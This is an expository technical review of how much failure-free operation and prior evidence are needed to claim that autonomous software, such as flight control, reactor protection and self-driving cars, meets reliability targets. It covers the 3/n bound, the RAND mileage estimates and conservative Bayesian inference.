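# Evidence that autonomous software is safe when failures are rare or slow to appear

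## Reliability targets and why feedback can be slow

Autonomous software acts without a person approving each step. A self-driving car steers and brakes, a reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when instrument readings go out of range, and a coding agent writes and changes other programs. Developers and regulators must decide when such a system is safe enough to use, and much of their argument is numerical. Someone chooses a reliability target, the highest failure rate the system may have. The developer then runs the system, counts the failures, divides by the amount of operation and infers the system's future failure rate. If that rate is below the target, the developer calls the system safe.

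Suppose a maker of delivery robots will tolerate one collision per 100,000 miles, and its robots collide four times in a million miles. That is one collision per 250,000 miles, which is within the limit. To predict next year's rate from this count, the company also needs evidence that a million miles is enough to rule out luck, that it heard about every collision, and that next year's robots will be similar to the ones it counted and run on similar streets.

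### Rates, faults and failures

Exposure is the amount of operation over which engineers count failures. For a system that works continuously, such as a car or a flight control computer, they measure exposure in hours or miles and state the failure rate per hour or per mile. A protection system sits idle for long periods and matters only when it is needed, so its target is a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when it should.

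The same reliability target is a much smaller number when stated per input than when stated per flight. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a program that handles ten inputs a second, a typical rate for flight control. To keep the chance of failure over a ten-hour flight to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

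A fault is a defect in the software, such as a wrong comparison in one line of code. A failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it should. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli point out that its faults are there from the start. A fault has no effect until an input triggers it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why statistics apply to software, even though some engineers have concluded that it is too deterministic for them. A program that failed on a certain input will fail on it again, but nobody knows when that input will next occur. The timing of software failures is therefore uncertain, as it is for a metal part that may crack, and a failure rate makes sense for both.

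A target also needs an evidence standard, meaning the kind and amount of evidence someone requires before trusting a system. Two regulators could agree on a target of one failure in 10,000 demands and still disagree about whether a mathematical proof can replace test results, or about how many tests are enough.

### Three targets

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises makers of large airliners on how to show that their systems are safe. Under this guidance, each "catastrophic failure condition" should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Such a condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

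The FAA recounts the number's rather rough origin. In the 1960s, the British officials who certified the Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million hours for all such causes together. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷ ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

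A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times in those hours. Manufacturers could not check such a low rate by waiting for accidents, and the FAA does not ask them to. They analyse the design in advance, using component failure rates where they need numbers. The FAA adds that the limit is not an accident-rate goal and that meeting it is not sufficient, because the design must also ensure that no single failure can lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

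To guard against mistakes in complex software, the FAA relies on a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous where the consequences of a malfunction are worse. Littlewood doubts that anyone can infer from a good process that software meets the 10⁻⁹ target. He accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. He also grants that the service records of recent airliners support the claims engineers made beforehand. He does not deny that engineers can build very reliable systems, but he questions whether an assessor can demonstrate that reliability before a system enters service.

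The nuclear example is Sizewell B, a British power station. Its primary protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired system as backup. In 1991 the government told Parliament that the nuclear inspectors would not consent to the use of this software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

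The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands. By Littlewood's account, the assessors had evidence about how the developers had produced the software, the results of intensive testing, and the largest static analysis of its type yet attempted (static analysis examines code without running it). All of this evidence had gaps. Some of the more complex code could not be analyzed this way, and the tests were not a representative sample of a real reactor's demands, so nobody could convert the results directly into a failure rate. The experts agreed that the evidence supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not one in 10,000. After a second look at the safety case for the whole plant, the lower reliability turned out to be good enough, and the requirement was relaxed to match.

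Britain's present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets a limit of this kind in its guidance to inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). ONR says the lowest failure probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴ per demand, though future techniques might change that. If the operator offers no robust justification, the claim should go no lower than about 0.3. The plant then gets very little credit for the system, because it could fail on three demands in ten.

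Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one death every 91 million miles. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

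Unlike the other two targets, this one is measured from how people drive, and it changes over time. The rate in 2021 was 1.38, so a car that only matched human drivers of that year would be about a quarter more deadly than human drivers in 2025. The rate also varies by state. NHTSA's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 were 0.47 for Minnesota and 1.60 for Mississippi.

At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. That is about 300 times the aviation figure, but the comparison is poor because the road rate includes deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while the aviation figure covers only one of the many ways an aircraft's systems might fail.

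### Four causes of slow feedback

Operational feedback is what people learn about a system's failures from its use in the real world. Four different things can delay it.

**The failure is rare.** Suppose a company has 1,000 self-driving cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year. If they kill people at the same rate per mile as human drivers did in 2025, the company should expect a death about every 22 months. Everyone will know about a death when it happens, but until then the company has little evidence of how deadly its cars are. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing its first year without a death, so a first year without a death is weak evidence of safety.

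Feedback can be slow when a fault is latent, meaning that it is already in the software but has not yet caused a visible failure. Littlewood reproduces figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large IBM products, grouped by how often each fault would cause a failure. About a third of the faults were in the slowest group, where a given fault would cause a failure about once every 5,000 years. At most about 1% were in the fastest group, where the average was once every 19 months.

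Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so most of the remaining faults take a long time to cause a failure. Littlewood shows this effect in a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing and repair, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long.

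A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use will appear about once a year if 5,000 copies of the program are running. If the fault is a security flaw, its rate in ordinary use doesn't predict how often it will be exploited, because attackers look for the input that triggers it.

**The harm is done but nobody has noticed.** The detection lag is the time between a harmful act, or the introduction of a fault, and someone noticing it. For a car crash it is usually seconds, because people are present and the damage is visible. For a program that stores customer records it can be years. Suppose a programmer or a coding agent introduces a security flaw, but the program still passes its tests and does its job. Much later, an intruder finds the flaw and copies the records. Because the originals are still in place, the company learns of the theft only when the data turn up for sale.

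A long lag between making a flaw and discovering it also makes software look safer than it is. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them contain a serious flaw, and every flaw takes exactly a year to come to light. After twelve months, the agent has made 12,000 changes with no known flaws. After eighteen months, it has made 18,000 changes, but only the 60 flaws from the first six months have surfaced, so the apparent flaw rate is 0.33%, a third of the true rate. The gap is wider if the agent's output is growing, because a larger share of its changes is too recent for their flaws to have appeared.

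Aircraft engineers handle one version of this problem with scheduled checks. The FAA uses the term "latent failure" for a failure that nobody detects when it occurs, such as a backup that stops working without setting off a warning. The longer the time between checks, the more likely it is that such a failure is present. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a latent failure that occurs four times per million hours can persist for 1,000 hours before a check, so its probability is 4 in 1,000. The limit is 1 in 1,000 when only one more failure would cause a catastrophe, so the design does not comply. Checking every 250 hours would bring the probability down to the limit. This method works because engineers know which part to check and how to tell whether it is working, so it can't be used for a kind of security flaw that nobody has thought of.

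**The software or its setting changes before enough evidence accumulates.** Littlewood considers a program that failed in testing and then received a fix. The fix may have worked, done nothing, or introduced a worse fault than the one it was meant to remove, and we cannot tell which from the program's earlier history. He argues that the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

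If the company with 1,000 cars releases new software every month, each version covers about 4 million miles before the next one replaces it. That is less than a twentieth of the distance over which human drivers average one death. Littlewood's rule is harsh here, since many updates change only a small part of the code, and throwing away tens of millions of miles over a minor correction seems wasteful. To keep the old miles, a developer needs an argument that the change could not have made the car more dangerous. This is hard to argue when the developer has retrained the neural network that drives the car.

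A program's reliability also depends on its environment, even if the code stays the same. Littlewood describes reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and he knows of no way to predict it for one environment from measurements in another. The Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996 with guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The launch exposed the software to conditions its designers had not provided for, and the rocket broke up within the first minute of flight.

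## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

A system that has never failed may have been lucky. To calculate the probability of a failure-free run, engineers usually model failures as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ failures per hour, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn).

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate λ compatible with this record is the rate at which a run of n hours would have a 5% chance of being failure-free. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the upper confidence bound is about 3/n failures per hour. The record makes rates above this bound implausible, but the true rate may be far lower.

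If the system fails once, the developer calculates the probability of at most one failure, e^(−λn)(1 + λn), which falls to 5% when λn is 4.74. If it fails twice, the probability of at most two failures falls to 5% when λn is 6.30. The table applies these bounds to the aviation target and to the 2013 death rate on American roads.

| Failures seen | Upper bound (95%) | Hours needed for one failure per billion hours | Miles needed for 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
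|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.0 billion | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 billion | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.3 billion | 578 million |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate that many. The road target is much easier to reach, but a company with 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would still need five and a half years without a death.

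The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose a car company plans to drive 275 million miles, records one death, and then extends the test to 435 million miles because the second row of the table allows one death at that distance. If its cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, being able to extend the test this way raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 8%. Further extensions would raise it more.

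A safe system can also fail the test. Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even cars with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one death over that distance. So 275 million miles is the minimum that could support the claim, and a developer should expect to need more.

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by another method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the assessor knows nothing beforehand and treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing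 therefore has only an even chance of getting through a second year. To be 99.9% sure that it will get through the next hour, the assessor needs about 1,000 hours without a failure.

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it, and this earlier evidence can reduce the failure-free operation they need to see. But Ladkin (2005) points out in *Taking Software Seriously* that Littlewood and Strigini's result limits what the test can add. If an assessor wants to end a test of feasible length confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours, she must have been about that confident when she started. Most of her confidence then comes from the earlier evidence and very little from the test.

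### Test times for flight software

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long engineers would have to test a flight program that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit fails on average once every ten billion hours, so engineers running a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive.

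The engineers would not learn much from one failure anyway. Butler and Finelli considered a test meant to accept a program that meets the target and reject one that fails ten times as often. They allowed the test a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the good program. If the engineers stop at the first failure, they will accept the bad program more than half the time. Waiting for a third failure cuts this to about 1%, but then the test takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

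These times depend heavily on how often the program receives an input. The flight program receives ten a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours. If another program has the same target but receives only one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli excluded such slow programs because they were writing about real-time control, but a reactor protection system is much closer to these programs, since it may go for months without a demand.

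### Miles for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, did similar calculations for self-driving cars. They worked out how far the cars must drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than the human rate, how far they must drive to measure their rate to within 20%, and how far they must drive to show that their rate is lower than the human rate if it is in fact 20% lower.

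For the third question they required 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They used the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed for each question at 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
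| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger than the first because precision depends on the number of failures. With x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 failures. If a company's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have to kill about 96 people before the company could measure their death rate this precisely.

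The distance in the third row depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock put it at 215 billion miles if the cars are only 5% safer, but one to two billion should be enough if they are twice as safe. The distance also depends on the statistical power required. A test of 5 billion miles would miss a real 20% improvement half the time.

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, or about 22 million miles a year. That fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. It was larger than any fleet they knew of in 2016, when Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Robotaxi companies now run much larger fleets, so the 500-year estimate is out of date, but the required mileages still hold, apart from changes in the human rate.

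Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Their calculation favors the developer in one respect, because it treats the human rate as exactly known. Police never hear of many minor crashes, and one estimate they cite would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. However, they note that fewer miles would be enough if a regulator required only that the cars be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact better.

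Crashes are common enough for a developer to count within a reasonable time. But to use crash counts to draw a conclusion about deaths, the developer has to assume that its cars' crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes.

### Finding and fixing faults

Engineers also test software to find and repair faults. A reliability growth model is meant to account for those repairs. It fits a curve to the failures seen so far and extends it to predict how reliable the repaired program will be.

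Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in Nagel and Skrivan's *Software Reliability* (1982), which reports an experiment that repeatedly ran several programs on independently generated inputs. As Nagel and Skrivan corrected errors, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 for the first bug and 0.00077 for the sixth. By extending the line, Butler and Finelli found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a ten-hour flight. The last bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or about once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

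For the six programs in the data, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The estimates depend on the line staying straight far beyond the data, which nobody can check because the test would take impossibly long.

Adams's IBM figures, which include many faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, show a similar pattern. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) concluded from his data that engineers could remove more than 60% of a product's errors yet cut its failure rate by less than 3%.

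One such fault hardly matters, but a large program may have many. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running. Together they make the program fail about once every five years. Testers who run it on ten machines for a year should expect to find two of the faults, and repairing both lowers the failure rate by 0.2%. Halving the rate would take about 3,500 machine-years of testing, because some 500 faults would each have to cause a failure before the testers could repair them.

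Ladkin infers from Adams's data that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures. This seems too pessimistic. The slow faults are a third of all faults, but they cause only a few percent of failures on the figures that Mills and colleagues give. Whether those few percent matter depends on the target. If a program fails once in 1,000 hours and engineers remove every fault except the slow ones that cause 3% of its failures, it will then fail about once in 33,000 hours. That rate is excellent for office software but 30,000 times too high for the aviation target.

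### Programs written separately

Engineers have long protected aircraft against hardware failures by installing duplicate parts. To apply the same idea to software, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. The computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote.

A majority vote among three versions greatly reduces the chance of failure if the versions fail independently. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. The vote goes wrong only when at least two versions are wrong together, which has a probability of about three in a trillion per run. For one run per second, Butler and Finelli calculated a chance of failure of about one in 100 million over an hour. Engineers could reach this figure by testing each version to a fairly modest standard. Without independence, the chance of failure could be anywhere between zero and about one in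 a hundred.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions were fairly reliable, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at 99% confidence. Some researchers disputed the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that others confirmed its conclusion. The result is not very surprising, since people who work separately can still misread the same sentence of a specification or forget the same unusual case.

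These experiments used programs that failed often enough for researchers to study their failures. They don't show that highly reliable versions would also fail together, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could settle this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the system for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would estimate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

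Writing several versions of a program may still make a system safer, but engineers cannot calculate how much safer by multiplying the versions' failure rates. They would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same target.

### What the bound assumes

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood argue that developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records to calculate reliability can do so only under strict conditions. In their example, a client has logged about 100 million hours of an operating system without a failure of the relevant function. The formula would give an upper bound of three failures per 100 million hours, but the client would have to demonstrate that the conditions were met.

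One condition for calculating a bound on the failure rate from failure-free hours is that the rate stays constant. Suppose a program has a counter that overflows after 200 days of continuous running, and its users restart it every week. A thousand machines will collect almost nine million failure-free hours in a year without coming near the overflow. If a new customer leaves the program running, it will fail on day 200. The bound calculated from those hours describes only how the program behaves under weekly restarts.

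The software must also stay the same, or the developer must argue that miles driven with earlier versions still count. The company with 1,000 cars might have to freeze its driving software for five and a half years. Few companies would want to do this, and a freeze would leave known faults unfixed in cars on the road.

The conditions of use must also be the same, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist on identical conditions, not merely similar ones. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode, in which it does not do its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. That combination never occurred during the recorded operation, so the record shows no failures. In a new installation the combination occasionally occurs, and the software fails each time, although the inputs are otherwise the same as before.

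This standard is too strict for vehicles on public roads, where no two days are identical. Engineers have to judge which differences matter, and they can be wrong. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer had deliberately tried to keep its software from depending on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of operation with good GPS reception would have revealed this. Similarly, miles driven in dry weather can't establish an upper limit on how often a car will crash in snow.

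Lastly, the developer must notice every failure. If it notices only half of them, a record of no known failures in n hours gives an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, and if it notices one in ten, the bound is 30/n. Usually the developer doesn't know what share it notices, so it cannot make this correction with confidence. Delays are easier to handle when their length is known. If every failure comes to light within a year, the developer can leave out the most recent year of operation and calculate the bound from the rest.

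### Modest targets

Measuring software reliability can still be worthwhile. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can often demonstrate modest levels of reliability and that the results are useful.

His argument for usefulness concerns how engineers decide what to improve. A system might fail either if a single mechanical part breaks, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with a probability of 1 in 100. Some engineers have no measured figure for the program, so they enter an absurdly small failure probability. The single mechanical part then looks like the main danger, and they spend their effort on it. But if they can justify only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together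 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times that of the single part. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to set the priorities right.

Ashmore also shows that such an estimate can take little computing time. To claim a failure probability of one in a million with 99% confidence, engineers need 4.61 million tests without a failure. His team built an automated system that ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, so it could finish them in about four hours. For very small programs, engineers can test every possible input instead of relying on statistics. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and 32 cores could try them all in under four hours.

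A self-driving car is a very different case, since even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^80,000 possible values. Engineers also need an automatic way to decide whether each output is correct. Ashmore's team had a formal specification that a computer could run alongside the program, but nobody has a comparable specification of good driving. Ashmore acknowledges that his numbers depend on test inputs that reflect real use, and that testing against requirements cannot reveal errors in the requirements.

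Despite their warnings, Ladkin and Littlewood think engineers should routinely demonstrate the reliability of safety software statistically, though they say they know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately. The method suits protection systems well because many of them return to the same starting state after each demand, so engineers can treat demands as independent trials. To claim one failure in 1,000 demands, the level the experts accepted for Sizewell B, engineers need about 3,000 representative demands without a failure at 95% confidence. The original requirement of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 at the same confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. Engineers can simulate that many demands, but making them representative of a real reactor is difficult, as the Sizewell assessors found.

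For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of number of tests, and the method soon becomes impractical. Ashmore calculates that showing with 99% confidence that software meets a target of one failure per million hours would take 4.61 million hours of failure-free testing, which he considers barely plausible. A thousand machines could complete those hours in a little over six months, if the developer could afford them and didn't change the software during that time.

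## Combining operating experience with earlier evidence

By the time a program enters service, engineers have usually reviewed its design, analysed its code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. The 3/n bound is calculated without this evidence. An assessor can include it with Bayesian statistics, which Littlewood and Strigini used. Her prior is her starting belief about the failure rate, expressed as a set of probabilities.

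### Updating a belief about a failure rate

Suppose an assessor thinks that a protection system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 10,000, and considers the two equally likely. The system then handles 300 demands without a failure. The chance of this is 4.9% at the higher failure rate and 97% at the lower one. She multiplies each prior probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.0245 and 0.485, and then divides both by their sum so that they add up to one. She is now 95% sure that the system has the lower failure rate. Her estimate of the chance of failure on the next demand has fallen from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,700.

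A real assessor has to decide how much weight to give every possible failure rate, not just two. Many people represent these weights with a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such a curve adds assumptions that nobody has justified. These assumptions may do no harm when there are many failures to learn from, but when there are few or none, they can determine the answer.

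*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives an example of a prior that looks cautious but isn't. An assessor is fairly confident, say 90%, that a program has no dangerous fault. She has no idea how often it would fail if it did have one, so she treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This seems very pessimistic, because it implies that a faulty program would fail on half of its demands on average, and she puts the chance of failure on the first demand at 5%. But after 1,000 demands without a failure, her estimate of the chance of failure on the next demand drops to about 1 in 9 million.

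Her prior gives a faulty program a 99.9% chance of failing more often than once in 1,000 demands, and most such programs would have failed during the test. She has therefore assumed, without meaning to, that any fault would show up quickly. Adams's IBM figures include many faults that were slow to appear, which suggests that this is a bad assumption.

### The worst prior that fits

With Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI), the assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend instead of a full prior distribution. For example, she might state 90% confidence that the program is free of dangerous faults. Many priors fit that statement, and she uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic result after the test.

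For a program that has not failed, Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a single failure probability, q. After n demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ).

The numerator is the probability that the program is faulty, survives n demands and then fails on the next. The denominator is the probability that it survives n demands, either because it has no fault or because its fault hasn't caused a failure. The assessor doesn't know q, so she looks for the value of q that makes the result as large as possible. The table shows the results after 1,000 demands.

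| Failure probability if faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty program passes the test | Chance that the program is faulty, after the test | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 300 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.005 in 100,000 |

The test would almost certainly have exposed the fault if q is large, while a fault with a tiny q has probably gone undetected but will rarely cause a failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore highest at an intermediate q of about 1 in 960, where it is 3.9 in 100,000. That is about 350 times the estimate from the seemingly cautious prior.

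An assessor with no particular confidence that the program is fault-free, who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, would get about 1 in 1,000 from the same test. So the 90% confidence improves the estimate about 25 times, even with the worst case assumed for everything else. (The 1 in 1,000 is not itself a worst case, since it also depends on a choice of prior.)

Confidence that a program is fault-free is especially useful for long predictions, because a program without faults never fails. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all without failing, engineers would have to show that it fails less than about once in 100,000 demands, or that there is a 90% chance that it has no faults. In another of their examples, a fleet of cars has used a safety system for a year without a failure. If the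 assessor was 50% confident beforehand that the system was fault-free, the chance of a second failure-free year is at least 80%. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who knew nothing beforehand, could put that chance at only 50%.

The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to predict. Suppose she wants the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 demands, after the same 1,000 successes. The worst q is now about 1 in 4,000, which gives a chance of 7.3%. Reusing the 1 in 960 from the earlier calculation would give 3.8%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of future demands, and stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, model and set of observations.

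### Miles for self-driving cars with a prior

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, which the 2020 paper extended, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied CBI to the question Kalra and Paddock had asked at RAND. They imagined a company that wants its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, which would mean 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before road testing, the assessor has some confidence θ that the cars meet this goal. She wants to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

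If nobody dies in n miles, the worst prior assumes that the cars either just meet the goal or are very slightly more deadly than human drivers. Writing ε for the goal and p for the human death rate per mile, her confidence after the test is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

With 90% prior confidence, the cars need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With only 10%, they need 476 million. The two methods require about the same mileage at about 50% prior confidence. But in RAND's method, 95% confidence means that cars deadlier than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, whereas in the Bayesian method it is the probability that these particular cars are safe enough, given the prior.

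CBI can also require more miles than RAND's method when the prior is strong. With the 90% prior, this happens if the company wants to claim a death rate less than about a third above its goal. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the assessor has not said how likely such rates are.

Deaths during the test increase the mileage required. If one person dies and the company wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, it would need 1.15 billion miles in total with a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues found that CBI needs 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal. The assessor has assumed that no car can be safer than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal are exactly that safe, so even one death is strong evidence that the tested cars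 don't meet it. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on a limit that nobody can measure. If the limit were one death per 10¹² miles, the same calculation would give about 2.2 billion miles.

### When the software or the setting changes

A company that updates its software, or moves its cars to another city, has to decide how much its old miles should count as evidence of safety. It can discard them, as Littlewood recommends after a repair, or count them all as if nothing had changed. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say existing practice is often all-or-nothing. They prefer to give old evidence partial credit, depending on how sure the assessor is that the change did not make the cars less safe.

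Zhao and colleagues worked out a version of this for the company whose cars had driven 69 million miles without a death. The assessor states her confidence that the new version of the software is no more deadly than the old one. If she is certain, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed with no earlier miles to count.

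The two calculations give this seemingly absurd result because they start from different beliefs. The assessor was 90% confident that cars running the old version met the company's goal, but she has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If she can defend the same 90% confidence in the new version directly, she can test it from scratch over 69 million miles.

As the old version accumulates miles, the number of miles the new version needs to show that it is safe falls at first but can eventually rise. An enormous distance without a death suggests that the old version was extremely safe. In the worst case, it was that safe only because it differed from the new version, so its record is little evidence of how safe the cars now on the road are.

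Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that stays in the same city as autumn and winter driving gives way to spring and summer driving. They count traffic scenarios instead of miles. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. For each season, she is also 80% confident that it fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. She wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

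They report that after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her confidence is at least 84.4% with no winter evidence, and at least 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. Those winter scenarios raise her confidence about as much as 120 summer ones would. More winter driving would add little because she is unsure whether the seasons are comparable. The exact figures may be slightly off, because the stated beliefs allow a confidence as low as 82.7% with no winter evidence. The example also leaves the software unchanged, and comparing weather records is much easier than showing that a retrained neural network is no worse than its predecessor.

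### Failure records that lack detail

A company may know that its software failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that checks each movement a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a false negative). They ask whether an assessor can safely use only the total number of failures, without separating the two types.

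As in the earlier work on cars, the assessor is 90% confident of a very low failure rate, here about one in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in some weaker limit. Whether the log records the type of failure matters only once the monitor has failed. Suppose it fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to regain her confidence. If she knows the type, and assumes that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, she needs about 10 trillion. If she knows the type but can't rule out that a good monitor never fails in that way, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

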